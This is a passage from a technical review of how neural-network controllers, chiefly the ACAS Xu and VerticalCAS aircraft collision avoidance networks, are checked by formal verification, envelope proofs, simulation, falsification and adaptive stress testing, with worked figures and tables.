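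They divided the ownship's vertical rate into 100 bands of 2 ft/s each and placed every straight segment so that the approximation could enlarge the unsafe region but never shrink it. They then used Reluplex to check nine VerticalCAS networks, each with six layers of 45 neurons. The 42,032 queries took 11 hours and produced 3,957 counterexamples. In about two thirds of these, the network's advisory was "clear of conflict".

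The straight segments apparently did not cause the counterexamples. For one of the networks, the researchers varied the segment length from 0.125 to 2 seconds and tried segments on both sides of the curve, and they found 1,476 counterexamples every time.

Many other counterexamples arose because the network switched between advisories slightly too early or too late. When the intruder is slightly above a certain altitude, only a descent is safeable, and when it is slightly below, only a climb is. The network has to switch at exactly the right point, but it only approximates the policy it learned from. The researchers concluded that no neural network would meet such a requirement in all situations. They proposed keeping the aircraft in states where at least two advisories are safeable, which would leave some room for the switch.

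Genin and colleagues reduced the work by checking only the critical states, where the choice of action decides whether the aircraft stay safe. They tested this approach on a simplified game between two aircraft flying towards each other at equal speeds. The intruder tries to intercept, and a small network with two layers of 16 neurons chooses the ownship's vertical acceleration.

They divided the state space into 23.2 million cubes, of which only 185,000, or 0.8%, were critical. The solver proved 21,400 of these safe and found a counterexample in more than 90% of the rest. But only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters ever entered a critical cube, so simulation could make this network look much better than it is.

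### VerSAILLE and Mosaic

Teuber and colleagues automated the step from envelope to network check with VerSAILLE. An existing technique, ModelPlex, turns the envelope into a formula for which actions are allowed in each state. VerSAILLE combines this formula with the invariant, and a verifier searches for an input inside the invariant for which the network produces a forbidden output. If no such input exists, a theorem guarantees that the safety proof still holds when the network replaces the envelope in the loop.

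The check may also cover only the range of inputs on which the network was trained. The guarantee then holds only while the system stays in that range.

For VerticalCAS, these queries contain up to 112 different conditions, many of them curved, nested up to nine levels deep. A second method, Mosaic, makes them manageable in four steps:

1. Enclose each curved condition between linear ones. For example, in the car problem the condition $p \ge v^2/200$ certainly holds for $v$ between 0 and 100 if $p \ge 12.5$ when $v \le 50$ and $p \ge 50$ when $v > 50$. A looser linear condition is needed on the other side.
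2. Divide the inputs into regions that don't overlap, and collect all the forbidden outputs for each region in one query. For one VerticalCAS network, simply expanding the formula could have given 39 trillion cases. Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries.
3. Give these queries to nnenum, which finds every region where the network might give a forbidden output. Within each of these regions, the network reduces to a single linear formula.
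4. Use a general arithmetic solver to test that linear formula against the original curved conditions, and discard any spurious counterexamples.

The last step makes the method complete, and it is practical because the solver handles a few input variables instead of hundreds of neurons. General solvers given the whole car network ran out of time or memory, or gave no answer.

The researchers applied this to eight VerticalCAS networks, one for each previous advisory except "clear of conflict", with an intruder in level flight.

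| Previous advisory | Result | Time (hours) | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| descend at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| climb at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| strengthen descent to at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| strengthen climb to at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
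| strengthen descent to at least 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| strengthen climb to at least 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

The long times are for finding every counterexample region. Finding the first one took between about 2 and 83 minutes. The number of regions is a poor measure of danger because the regions differ in size. For the "do not climb" network, the linear conditions alone left spurious counterexamples, so the proof needed the fourth step.

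In one counterexample, the previous advisory was to climb at least 1,500 ft/min. The network then advised a strengthened descent of at least 1,500 ft/min, which led to an NMAC 6 seconds later. Continuing the climb would have kept the aircraft apart, because the current advisory is still safe in every state in the invariant.

A reversal can do this, for example, when the ownship is climbing at 25 ft/s, the intruder is level at the same altitude, and 6 seconds remain. If the climb continues, the ownship ends up 150 ft above the intruder. If the pilot instead accelerates downward at a third of gravity, the ownship takes 4.7 seconds to go from climbing to descending at 25 ft/s, and by then it is back at the intruder's altitude. In the remaining 1.3 seconds it descends only 33 ft.

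The two "safe" results don't make the whole system safe. For example, the "do not climb" network can order a descent, after which one of the unsafe networks makes the next decision. A less thorough search with a climbing or descending intruder also found counterexamples for both "safe" networks.

### Two verdicts on VerticalCAS

The grid proof by Julian and Kochenderfer, which found no reachable NMAC in VerticalCAS, tested different networks and addressed a different question, so these results do not necessarily contradict it.

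| | Grid proof | VerSAILLE |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 of 25 neurons | 6 of 45 neurons |
| States covered | those reachable from $\tau = 40$ s, or after an intruder arrives from far above or below | all states in the invariant with $\tau$ from 6 to 40 s |
| Altitude difference | up to 3,000 ft | up to 8,000 ft |
| Ownship's vertical rate | up to 2,500 ft/min | up to 6,000 ft/min |
| Acceleration, ordinary climb or descent | 12.2 ft/s², give or take up to 5 | at least 8.0 ft/s² |
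| Acceleration, strengthened climb or descent | 13.4 ft/s², give or take up to 5 | at least 10.7 ft/s² |
| "Clear of conflict" | included | ignored |
| Requirement | no NMAC is reachable | every new advisory is safe to follow indefinitely |

The difference in networks is enough to remove the contradiction, because a proof about one set says nothing about the other.

The same set of networks could pass the grid proof and fail VerSAILLE's check, mainly because the two methods consider different starting states. The grid proof follows the networks' decisions from 40 seconds before loss of horizontal separation. If those decisions always resolve the conflict early, the aircraft never reach a state in which a network would reverse a climb with 6 seconds left. VerSAILLE still checks that state if it lies in the invariant.

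The assumed strength of the pilot's response doesn't explain the difference, because the grid proof at its widest setting covers weaker responses than the minimums in VerSAILLE's envelope. The envelope is more permissive than the grid proof in letting the pilot climb or descend much faster than the advisory requires.

VerSAILLE accepts "clear of conflict" in every state, following the earlier work on ACAS X, which makes its check easier for the networks to pass. The grid proof, in contrast, covers what happens after that advisory. VerSAILLE's check could miss many failures as a result, because "clear of conflict" accounted for about two thirds of the counterexamples that Julian and colleagues found in networks of the same size.

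It is unclear whether VerSAILLE's larger networks would cause an NMAC in a flight that starts at $\tau = 40$ seconds. Running the grid analysis on them could settle this, but if it failed, someone would still have to trace a real flight from the start to one of the counterexamples.

### The price of an envelope

The method works only if somebody has already found and proved an envelope. This takes a few lines of algebra for the car, but for ACAS X it took a research team and a theorem prover, and the model covers only vertical advisories. The VerticalCAS check also uses the envelope for an intruder that flies straight, not the later one for an intruder that manoeuvres.

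An envelope may also forbid safe behaviour. Suppose an intruder is flying level 2,000 ft above the ownship, with 40 seconds until loss of horizontal separation. The advisory "climb at least 1,500 ft/min" permits a climb of 3,000 ft/min, which would bring the ownship to the intruder's altitude just as horizontal separation is lost. The envelope therefore forbids the advisory, although following it for one second would do no harm. A network that issues this advisory fails the check even if it would always change the advisory in time. Looser envelopes such as the safeable regions avoid some of these failures, but the proof is harder because it must also cover later advisories.

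Because the check is strict, it can reveal faults that testing misses. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and the airship flew for 30,000 time steps without a crash. The check then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions led to a crash only after particular sequences of gusts, which the random wind in the test almost never produced.

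### Antibiotic doses

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division of labour for a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The network chooses a dose every 12 hours based on the concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a limit $C_{\text{safe}}$, however many doses the patient receives.

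After an oral dose, the concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose, so the rule for a dose $D$ given at concentration $c$ is linear:

$$c + kD \le C_{\text{safe}}$$

The constant $k$ depends on how fast the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug and on the volume $V$ through which it spreads. For example, if absorption is twice as fast as elimination, $k = 1/(2V)$ and the largest allowed dose is $2V(C_{\text{safe}} - c)$.

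The researchers used Rocq, a general-purpose theorem prover, to prove by induction on the number of doses that obeying this rule at every dose is enough. Each dose must have peaked before the next one, so the contribution of earlier doses can only fall, and the rule leaves enough room for the new dose. Marabou then checks that the network, which has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, obeys the rule. The Vehicle language generates both the Marabou query and the corresponding Rocq assumption from a single specification, which reduces the risk that the two halves of the proof are about different properties.

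Giving no drug always satisfies this rule, just as full braking is always allowed in the car. A collision avoidance system has no such fallback, because any advisory, including "clear of conflict", can be wrong in some encounters. An envelope is therefore much easier to find for dosing than for aircraft.

The dosing proof also has gaps. Rocq accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom, so an error in the solver could invalidate the result. The total concentration in the theorem includes only the controller's doses. Any vancomycin already in the patient's blood affects the first dose but is missing from the later total. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats an infection. A network that gave almost no drug would also satisfy the safety property.

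## Simulation: measuring collision risk and looking for failures

A proof covers every flight its model allows, but the model leaves out much of what happens in the air. Real sensors are noisy, some pilots ignore advisories, and intruders turn without warning. A simulation can include all of this because the computer only has to run the system, but it covers only the flights it runs. Researchers use simulation to estimate how often NMACs would happen and to find particular flights that end in one.

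### Where the encounters come from

An estimate of collision risk depends on the encounters simulated, which are drawn from an encounter model. This is a probability distribution over how two aircraft meet and manoeuvre, usually built from records of real flights. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) trace the first such model to 1984, when the research organisation MITRE used radar data from 12 US sites to model vertical motion only. The models for ACAS X used nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, according to the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues.

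The builders first search the tracks for pairs of aircraft that came close to each other, and record their altitudes, speeds, turns and climbs. They then fit a Bayesian network, which expresses a complicated joint distribution as a product of simpler ones. With three variables, for example, it could be

$$P(\text{altitude}, \text{speed}, \text{climb}) = P(\text{altitude})\,P(\text{speed} \mid \text{altitude})\,P(\text{climb} \mid \text{altitude}, \text{speed})$$

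Aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster, and the second factor preserves that link. If the model drew altitude and speed separately, it would produce many unrealistic combinations of the two. A second network gives the probability of each change in the aircraft's motion from one time step to the next. To create an encounter, the program draws a starting state from the first network and then repeatedly draws the next step from the second.

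When air traffic controllers are talking to both aircraft, their instructions link the two flight paths, so a "correlated" model generates the paths together. An "uncorrelated" model generates each path separately, which suits pilots who fly by sight without a controller. Airspace Encounter Models' *Technical Documentation* credits MIT Lincoln Laboratory with developing most of the public models. When there is too little data on a new type of aircraft, as there may be, model builders have to rely on expert judgement.

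### Risk ratios

Kuchar (2005) describes the safety evaluation that the international aviation community considers necessary for certifying a collision avoidance system. Analysts build an encounter model, simulate millions of encounters, and study how component failures would change the result. His example is TCAS on the Global Hawk, a large unmanned aircraft.

The main safety measure is the risk ratio:

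$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{NMAC with the system})}{P(\text{NMAC without it})}$$

A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a ratio of 0.1 means it removes 90% of the risk. Earlier studies estimated that TCAS divides collision risk by about 8 (a ratio of about 0.125) if one aircraft has it, and by about 62 (a ratio of about 0.016) if both have it and follow its advisories. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten would be an actual collision.

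The choice of encounters greatly affects these numbers. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces results for TCAS and a development version of ACAS Xa on three sets of encounters.

| Encounter set | Number of encounters | NMACs per 10,000, TCAS | NMACs per 10,000, ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.179 | 1.744 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.361 | 3.627 | 17% |
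| SA01 | 100,000 | 410.6 | 187.3 | 54% |

The same version of ACAS Xa has over a hundred times as many NMACs per encounter in the third encounter set as in the first, so an NMAC probability means little unless the encounter set is also reported.

### The compressed networks in simulation

Julian and colleagues compared their networks with the lookup table rather than with flying without a system, so they report NMAC probabilities, not risk ratios. They ran three-dimensional simulations with sensor noise, testing the single large network on 1.5 million encounters. They then updated the table to stop the system from interrupting its turn advisories with "clear of conflict" before testing the sets of 45 small networks on 10 million encounters.

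| System | Encounters | NMACs per 10,000 | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 1.5 million | 1.546 | 55.5% | 0.74% |
| Single large network | 1.5 million | 1.272 | 53.1% | 0.69% |
| Updated table | 10 million | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.70% |
| 45 networks, first version | 10 million | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.75% |
| 45 networks, jump in scores removed from training | 10 million | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.35% |
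| 45 networks, online costs also used in training | 10 million | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.14% |

The first set of 45 networks had 25% more NMACs than the table it imitated. It also alerted less often. In later versions, the alert rate rose towards the table's level and the NMAC rate fell.

Some of the differences could be due to chance. If every encounter counted equally, the updated table had about 1,472 NMACs and the final networks about 1,451. Chance alone would typically move each count by nearly 40, so these counts do not show that either is safer. The single network had about 191 NMACs against 232, a difference roughly twice what one would expect from chance, which suggests but does not establish that it is safer. The first set of small networks had far too many extra NMACs for chance to explain. These comparisons are somewhat more precise if both systems flew exactly the same encounters.

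These small networks differ slightly from the prototype networks used in verification, so the results don't apply exactly to those networks. Bak and Tran also point out that a simulation with sensor noise doesn't show whether an NMAC came from the noise or from the system itself.

### Collisions that the system causes

A low risk ratio can hide collisions like the tail chase, which the system itself caused. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 encounters end in an NMAC when nobody has a collision avoidance system. With the system, 90 of those end safely and 10 still end in an NMAC. But three encounters that would have been harmless now end in one too. The risk ratio is

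$$\frac{10 + 3}{100} = 0.13$$

A system that failed to resolve 13 encounters and caused no NMACs would have the same ratio.

To separate the two kinds of failure, analysts can simulate each encounter twice, with and without the system, and count the encounters that end in an NMAC only with the system.

Some such cases are hard to avoid. A system may order a sensible turn just before the intruder unexpectedly turns the same way, and a designer can reasonably accept a few of these cases if the system prevents many more collisions. That justification doesn't apply to the tail chase, because the intruder never turned.

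### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system has an NMAC with probability $p$ in each encounter. The chance of seeing none in $n$ independent encounters is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A clean run of 1.5 million encounters therefore shows that the rate is below about 2 in a million. Showing that it is below one in a billion would take three billion clean encounters.

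The bound holds only for encounters drawn from the same model, and only if the designers did not tune the system on those encounters. ACAS X's developers spent 15 months tuning the system by alternately simulating and adjusting it, so a valid bound needs encounters that were not used in the tuning.

The bound also doesn't show whether a failure exists. Bak and Tran demonstrated this with the prototype networks, which their backward search had already found to be unsafe. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random flights with both aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 batches with the vertical gap closing. They kept the favourable assumptions of that search. The intruder started between 60,760 and 63,160 ft away, and they drew both speeds and both angles uniformly from the networks' full range. In the second group, $\tau$ started between 25 and 160 seconds.

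| | Same altitude | Closing vertical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per batch, on average | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Mean ownship speed in a collision | 133.4 ft/s | 175.4 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a collision, random flights | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a reported collision, backward search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

With an average of 0.07 collisions per batch, the chance that a batch contains none is $e^{-0.07}$, or about 93%. Someone who ran one batch would most likely see no collisions and conclude that the rate was below 2 in a million. That would be correct, since the measured rate is about one in 21 million, but the system can still collide.

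Most of the collisions in level flight involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, whose mean speed was 997.8 ft/s. One sentence in Bak and Tran's paper reverses the two, but their averages show that the intruder was faster. The 150 million random flights at the same altitude produced no collision with the ownship flying faster than 452.3 ft/s, although the backward search found one at nearly twice that speed.

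Like Sheikhi and Bak's figures, these rates don't estimate the risk in real traffic, because the speeds and angles were drawn uniformly rather than from an encounter model.

### Importance sampling

To estimate a small probability with fewer runs, researchers can draw dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then correct for it. If the encounter model gives encounter $x$ probability $p(x)$ and the simulation draws it with probability $q(x)$, the estimate from $n$ runs is

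$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ ends in an NMAC}]$$

The last factor is 1 for an NMAC and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose one encounter in 1,000 is of a dangerous type, 1% of those end in an NMAC, and no others do. The true rate is one in 100,000. We would expect one NMAC in 100,000 ordinary runs, so the estimate could easily be zero or twice the true value. If the simulation instead draws the dangerous type half the time, about 500 of the 100,000 runs end in an NMAC, and each has weight $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. The weighted total is again about one, which gives the right rate, with a typical error of only about 4.5%.

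The difficulty is choosing $q$. The cross-entropy method starts with a rough choice, runs simulations, shifts the distribution towards those that came closest to failing, and repeats. If the final distribution never produces some type of encounter, such as tail chases, the estimate omits the risk from those encounters, and the calculated margin of error does not reflect the omission.

More sampling can't correct a wrong model of pilots or sensors. Stroeve (2023), in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, simulated more of the variation in both and found that conventional estimates of NMAC probability were often too low. The error was consistently larger for ACAS Xa than for TCAS. Pilot behaviour contributed most to the remaining risk, and pilots who didn't respond at all affected it much more than the choice between the two systems did. Developers can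 compare simulations with flight tests, and the ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters partly to do this. But the close encounters where accuracy matters most are too dangerous to stage.

### Falsification

Falsification drops the aim of estimating a probability and searches directly for a run that violates a requirement. It needs a score that shows how close each run came. For an NMAC, with horizontal distance $d(t)$ and vertical distance $h(t)$ in feet, a suitable score is

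$$r = \min_t\; \max\big(d(t) - 500,\; h(t) - 100\big)$$

The formula uses a maximum because either kind of separation is enough, and the minimum picks out the worst moment of the flight. If the aircraft are 450 ft apart horizontally and 250 ft apart vertically at that moment, the score is $\max(-50, 150) = 150$. A negative score means an NMAC. Researchers call this a robustness score, and they usually write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a language for requirements about behaviour over time that defines such a score for each one.

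The search then becomes a minimisation problem. One common method, simulated annealing, makes a small random change to the starting state or the intruder's path and runs the simulation again. It keeps any change that lowers the score. If the score rises by $\Delta$, it still keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. Accepting some increases helps keep the search from getting stuck near the first good candidate. At $T = 100$, the method accepts a rise of 100 ft about 37% of the time, and at $T = 20$ less than 1% of the time.

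Such searches have had mixed results on neural controllers. Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, used reinforcement learning to train controllers for nine industrial systems, including cruise control, a chemical reactor and a rocket landing. They tried four search methods from two established tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo, with 30 attempts per controller and up to 300 simulations per attempt. Every method missed violations that another one found. In a fuel control system from Toyota, Breach's two methods found violations in one neural controller in 30 and 10 of the 30 attempts, while S-TaLiRo's two methods never did. With the traditional controller in the same system, S-TaLiRo's methods succeeded 9 and 11 times and Breach's never did. Testing with either tool alone would have made one of the two controllers look safe.

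*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents Synthify, a newer tool that speeds up each search by replacing the neural controller with one or a few linear formulas that behave similarly and run faster. When there are several requirements, a search tends to keep finding violations of the one that is easiest to break, so Synthify usually works on the most promising requirement but sometimes picks one at random. On eight control systems, it found its first violation 12.8 times faster than PSY-TaLiRo, a leading tool, and its violations covered more than twice as many of the requirements.

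*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) presents a method that learns equations of motion for the whole system from a few recorded runs. It uses them to calculate the input that should give the lowest score, then tries that input on the real system. If the system doesn't fail, the method adds the new run to its data and learns better equations. On competition benchmarks, it needed orders of magnitude fewer runs than methods that don't model the dynamics.

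Both ideas help most when each run is slow. A prototype ACAS Xu network runs very quickly, so run time is probably a smaller obstacle there than sudden jumps in the score. A slight change in the starting position can switch an advisory and send the ownship the other way, and the resulting jump gives the search little guidance.

### Adaptive stress testing

Finding a failure in a collision avoidance system is often too easy to be useful, because an intruder that suddenly dives at the ownship can defeat any system. Lee and colleagues therefore searched for the most likely sequence of events that ends in an NMAC. They tested prototypes of ACAS Xa, which use lookup tables rather than neural networks, but the method needs no access to the system's internals and would work the same way on a network.

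Adaptive stress testing treats the search as a reinforcement learning problem in which the learner controls the environment. At each second it chooses the disturbance $x$, here the pilots' random manoeuvres, and receives the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the flight ends in an NMAC} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

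where $R_E$ is a fixed reward, $d$ is the closest distance between the aircraft, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the likelihood of the disturbance in state $s$. The logarithms add up to the log-likelihood of the whole sequence. A failure that needs two one-in-ten manoeuvres scores $-4.6$ for likelihood, while a failure that needs a single one-in-1,000 manoeuvre scores $-6.9$, so the learner prefers the first.

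The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers could not read or reset, so they let the learner choose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same seeds reproduce the same flight, so the learner can return to any earlier point by replaying them from the start. The learner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of choices and runs more trials on branches that have given high rewards, while still sometimes trying branches it has explored less.

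In the simulations, every aircraft carried the same system and had noiseless sensors. Pilots followed their first advisory after five seconds and later ones after three. Simulations with two aircraft began from states in the Lincoln Laboratory encounter model that were selected because they were likely to lead to an NMAC. Those with three began with the aircraft placed around a circle, all heading for the centre.

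| Search | Encounters searched | Encounters in which it found an NMAC |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa, two aircraft | 100 | 18 |
| ACAS Xa, three aircraft | 100 | 25 |
| NMAC with ACAS Xa but not with TCAS | 2,700 | 10 |
| NMAC with TCAS but not with ACAS Xa | 2,700 | 22 |

The learner searches for manoeuvres that cause NMACs, so the 18 in 100 is not a collision rate. In the other 82 encounters, an NMAC may be impossible, or the search may have missed one. Ordinary random simulation found no NMACs in the same computing time.

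Most of the two-aircraft failures happened only when several unlucky events coincided. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude between the advisory to climb and the pilot's response, so the pilot began climbing from below the intruder. In others, a pilot first manoeuvred against the advisory, or an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated towards the other as they were about to pass. Earlier alerts would prevent some of these failures but cause more unnecessary alerts in ordinary flight.

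One of the three-aircraft failures was much more likely under the model than most of the others. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they go above and below it. In this case all three received conflicting messages, followed the same climb rate, and closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

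The last two rows of the table come from a version of the method that runs two simulators side by side and rewards an NMAC in only one of them. In one encounter, two aircraft were climbing and descending towards each other at more than 70 ft/s. TCAS issued no advisory, and they passed safely. ACAS X told both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could comply. ACAS X then strengthened its advisories in the same directions, which brought them back together. The alert appears to have caused the NMAC, although the simulators can draw different random manoeuvres once the two simulations diverge.

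## Putting proofs and simulation together

Proof and simulation can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. Simulation can find collisions but cannot rule them out, and a failed proof does not necessarily mean that a collision can happen.

The simplest way to combine proof and simulation is to use them for separate questions. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*, a software tutorial, applies formal checks to the 45 prototype networks and then tests them inside a simulated flight system. This proves properties of single advisories, but the closed loop is only tested. The combinations below apply both methods to the same question.

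| Combination | What goes in | What comes out | What is guaranteed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, then prove | a simulator and a requirement | a failing flight, or a range worth trying to prove | nothing until the proof succeeds |
| Replay and refine | an apparent failure from a proof attempt | a real failure, or a finer approximation | a failure that survives the replay is real under the model |
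| Steer the search | reachable sets | the situations still worth simulating | the discarded situations are safe under the model |
| Check the tool | a reachable set and simulated flights | a flight outside the set, or an idea of how loose the set is | a flight outside the set reveals an error |
| Test the plant model | recorded flights | mismatches, if there are any | a statistical limit on how often mismatches occur |
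| Prove part, sample the rest | a proof for some encounters and random flights from the others | one limit on the probability of an NMAC | the limit holds at the stated confidence if the models are right |

### Searching before proving

A grid proof can take hundreds of CPU-hours, and attempting one is a waste of time if the claim is false. A few hours of simulation beforehand may show that it is.

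The rarer a failure is, the more random flights it takes to find one. In Bak and Tran's random flights with the prototype networks, about one in 88,000 ended in a collision when the aircraft shared an altitude. At that rate, about 264,000 flights would find a collision with 95% probability. When the vertical gap was closing, the rate was one in 21 million, and reaching the same probability would take about 64 million flights. One million flights would almost certainly refute the safety claim in the first case, but would miss the failure in the second about 95% of the time.

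The search can also show where a proof might succeed. For example, it found no collisions in six of Sheikhi and Bak's benchmarks when $\tau$ started above 25 seconds. Finding no collisions adds nothing to the eventual guarantee, though, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on earlier simulation.

### Replaying apparent failures

The quickest way to check a failure reported by a proof attempt is to simulate it. In the earlier example, a state $x$ starts between −1 and 1 and halves at every step. Suppose any state above 1.2 is unsafe.

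1. A tool that drops the link between the state and the control gets a next state of up to 1.5, which is unsafe.
2. A replay from $x = 1$, the most dangerous start, gives 0.5. The reported failure was spurious.
3. The tool cuts the starting range into four pieces and tries again. The limit falls to 0.75, which proves that the first step is safe.

This loop is known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. In a real system the second step is less conclusive, because an apparent failure usually covers a set of starting states and a replay tests only one. Even if that flight is safe, a flight from a nearby starting state may still crash. Bak and Tran reduce this problem by choosing a point well inside the set.

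Refinement can be limited to the cells that are still in doubt. Halving every spacing in Bak and Tran's grid splits each cell into 32, but if only one cell in 1,000 is in doubt, splitting only those cells increases the total by about 3%. Bak and Tran point out that a search for counterexamples can go directly to the regions that failed on the coarser grid.

A proof about the approximation applies to the real system only if the approximation includes everything the real system can do, and Bak and Tran's rounding does not ensure that it does.

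### Steering the search with reachable sets

Falsification tools often spend most of their time on safe situations. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses reachable sets to remove those situations before the search begins.

Their method is for ordinary control code. Suppose a program has four branches, such as "engine speed high, vehicle speed low", and runs ten times. It can then follow $4^{10}$, or about a million, different sequences of branches. (The five ACAS Xu advisories create a similar problem, with almost ten million possible sequences in ten seconds.) RampoNN arranges the sequences in a tree and works through it as follows:

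1. For each branch of the code, a solver finds the smallest and largest command that the branch can ever produce.
2. A neural network trained on simulations predicts the motion. RampoNN calculates bounds on the states that could follow from those commands, and widens them by an assumed limit on the network's prediction error.
3. A second network computes the robustness score, and RampoNN calculates bounds on it for all the remaining steps.
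4. If the lower bound is positive, every continuation is safe and RampoNN discards that part of the tree. If the upper bound is negative, every continuation is a violation. Otherwise it extends the sequence by one more branch.
5. The falsification tool S-TaLiRo searches the full-length sequences that are still uncertain.

The bounds have to be tight, or almost nothing gets discarded. Tsujio and colleagues therefore replaced ReLUs with polynomials in Bernstein form, whose values always lie between their smallest and largest coefficients. This also works for the score, which consists of minimums and maximums, because

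$$\min(a,b) = \frac{(a+b) - |a-b|}{2}$$

and a polynomial can approximate the absolute value. On the range from −1 to 1, the simplest version replaces $|x|$ with $(1+x^2)/2$. Its coefficients are 1, 0 and 1, so a program can bound it between 0 and 1 without splitting into cases. The approximation is wrong by 0.5 at $x = 0$, but higher degrees do better, and RampoNN widens the score by a limit on the remaining error.

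The tests used a water tank and a car engine, with up to ten decisions and a three-hour time limit. S-TaLiRo on its own timed out without finding any of the failures that need a long sequence of decisions. A version of RampoNN with ReLU networks also timed out, and left nearly every sequence uncertain. The Bernstein version found the most failures and was the only method to find the deepest ones in the engine.

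A repair exercise also used the engine, with the requirement that the vehicle stay below 100 mph or the engine below 4,300 revolutions per minute. RampoNN found a violation in the first controller, a single formula, in 40 seconds. The developer then added a safety mode for speeds above 80 mph. About a minute later, RampoNN found a new violation, caused by the switch into the safety mode after five normal steps. The third version had four branches, and RampoNN found no violation in 17 minutes of analysis.

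That last result is weaker than a proof if any sequences were still uncertain, because S-TaLiRo can miss violations. RampoNN also assumes a limit on the prediction error, and the discarded sequences are guaranteed to be safe only if that limit is correct. The tests did not include a neural controller or an aircraft.

### Using simulated flights to check the tools

Simulated flights can also test the proof software. If a tool's output is supposed to contain every reachable state, every simulated flight from the same starting set must stay inside it. A single flight outside it means that the output is wrong or that the tool and the simulator use different models.

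If every flight stays inside, the empty space around them suggests how loose the set is. Tsujio and colleagues turn this into a score:

$$\text{tightness} = \frac{V_{\text{computed}} - V_{\text{sampled}}}{V_{\text{sampled}}} \times 100\%$$

$V_{\text{computed}}$ is the volume of the computed box, and $V_{\text{sampled}}$ is the volume of the smallest box containing about ten million random samples. A negative score indicates that the tool is unsound. For the water tank, the smallest ReLU network scored 324% and the smallest Bernstein network 88%. For the engine, the largest Bernstein network scored 1,901%, so its box had about 20 times the sampled volume. The paper's text gives this score as 19%, but the volumes in its table give 1,901%. The largest ReLU network's box had more than 300,000 times the sampled volume.

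These scores depend on more than how tight the bounds are. The published volumes imply that every network for the same system was compared with the same sampled box, although the networks made different predictions. A network that predicts the motion badly can therefore get a poor score even if its bounds are tight. Random samples also tend to miss the extreme corners of a set, which makes any tool's bounds look looser than they are.

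Katz and colleagues similarly compared their limits on the probability of an NMAC in VerticalCAS with the results of 1,000 simulations from each starting state they tested. The simulated probabilities followed the same pattern as the computed limits and never exceeded them in the cases they plotted. The limit for level flight, 0.0473, would correspond to about 47 NMACs in 1,000 flights. Chance alone would typically move that count by about 7, so the test would catch a badly wrong limit but could miss a slightly unsound one.

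The check also works in the other direction. Early in Katz and colleagues' project, the probability calculation exposed an error in the bounds used to generate the networks' policy. They say the error could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Testing the plant model against real flights

A tool can be correct and still analyse an aircraft that does not exist. Conformance testing compares the plant model with recorded flights, or with a much more detailed simulator. Let $F(s,a)$ be the set of states that the model allows one second after advisory $a$ in state $s$. For every recorded second, the test is whether

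$$s_{t+1} \in F(s_t, a_t)$$

after allowing for measurement error.

Suppose a proof assumes that "strong left" immediately produces a turn of 3 degrees per second, give or take 0.2. A real aircraft has to roll into the turn first. If its heading barely changes during the first second, the recorded flight fails the test. At 200 ft/s, an immediate turn moves the aircraft 512 ft sideways in ten seconds, while a turn delayed by one second moves it only about 416 ft.

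The problem would be hard to see in one second of position data, because even the immediate turn moves the aircraft only about 5 ft sideways in that time. It would be visible immediately in recorded headings, and also in positions recorded over a longer period.

Adding the delay to the state is the better way to cover the flight, since the model can then allow one late second and require a proper turn afterwards. Julian and Kochenderfer did something similar for late pilots by keeping track of the last three advisories. Widening the range of turn rates instead would mean allowing any rate from zero to 3.2 degrees per second in every second. The model would then include an aircraft that never turns, and the proof would fail.

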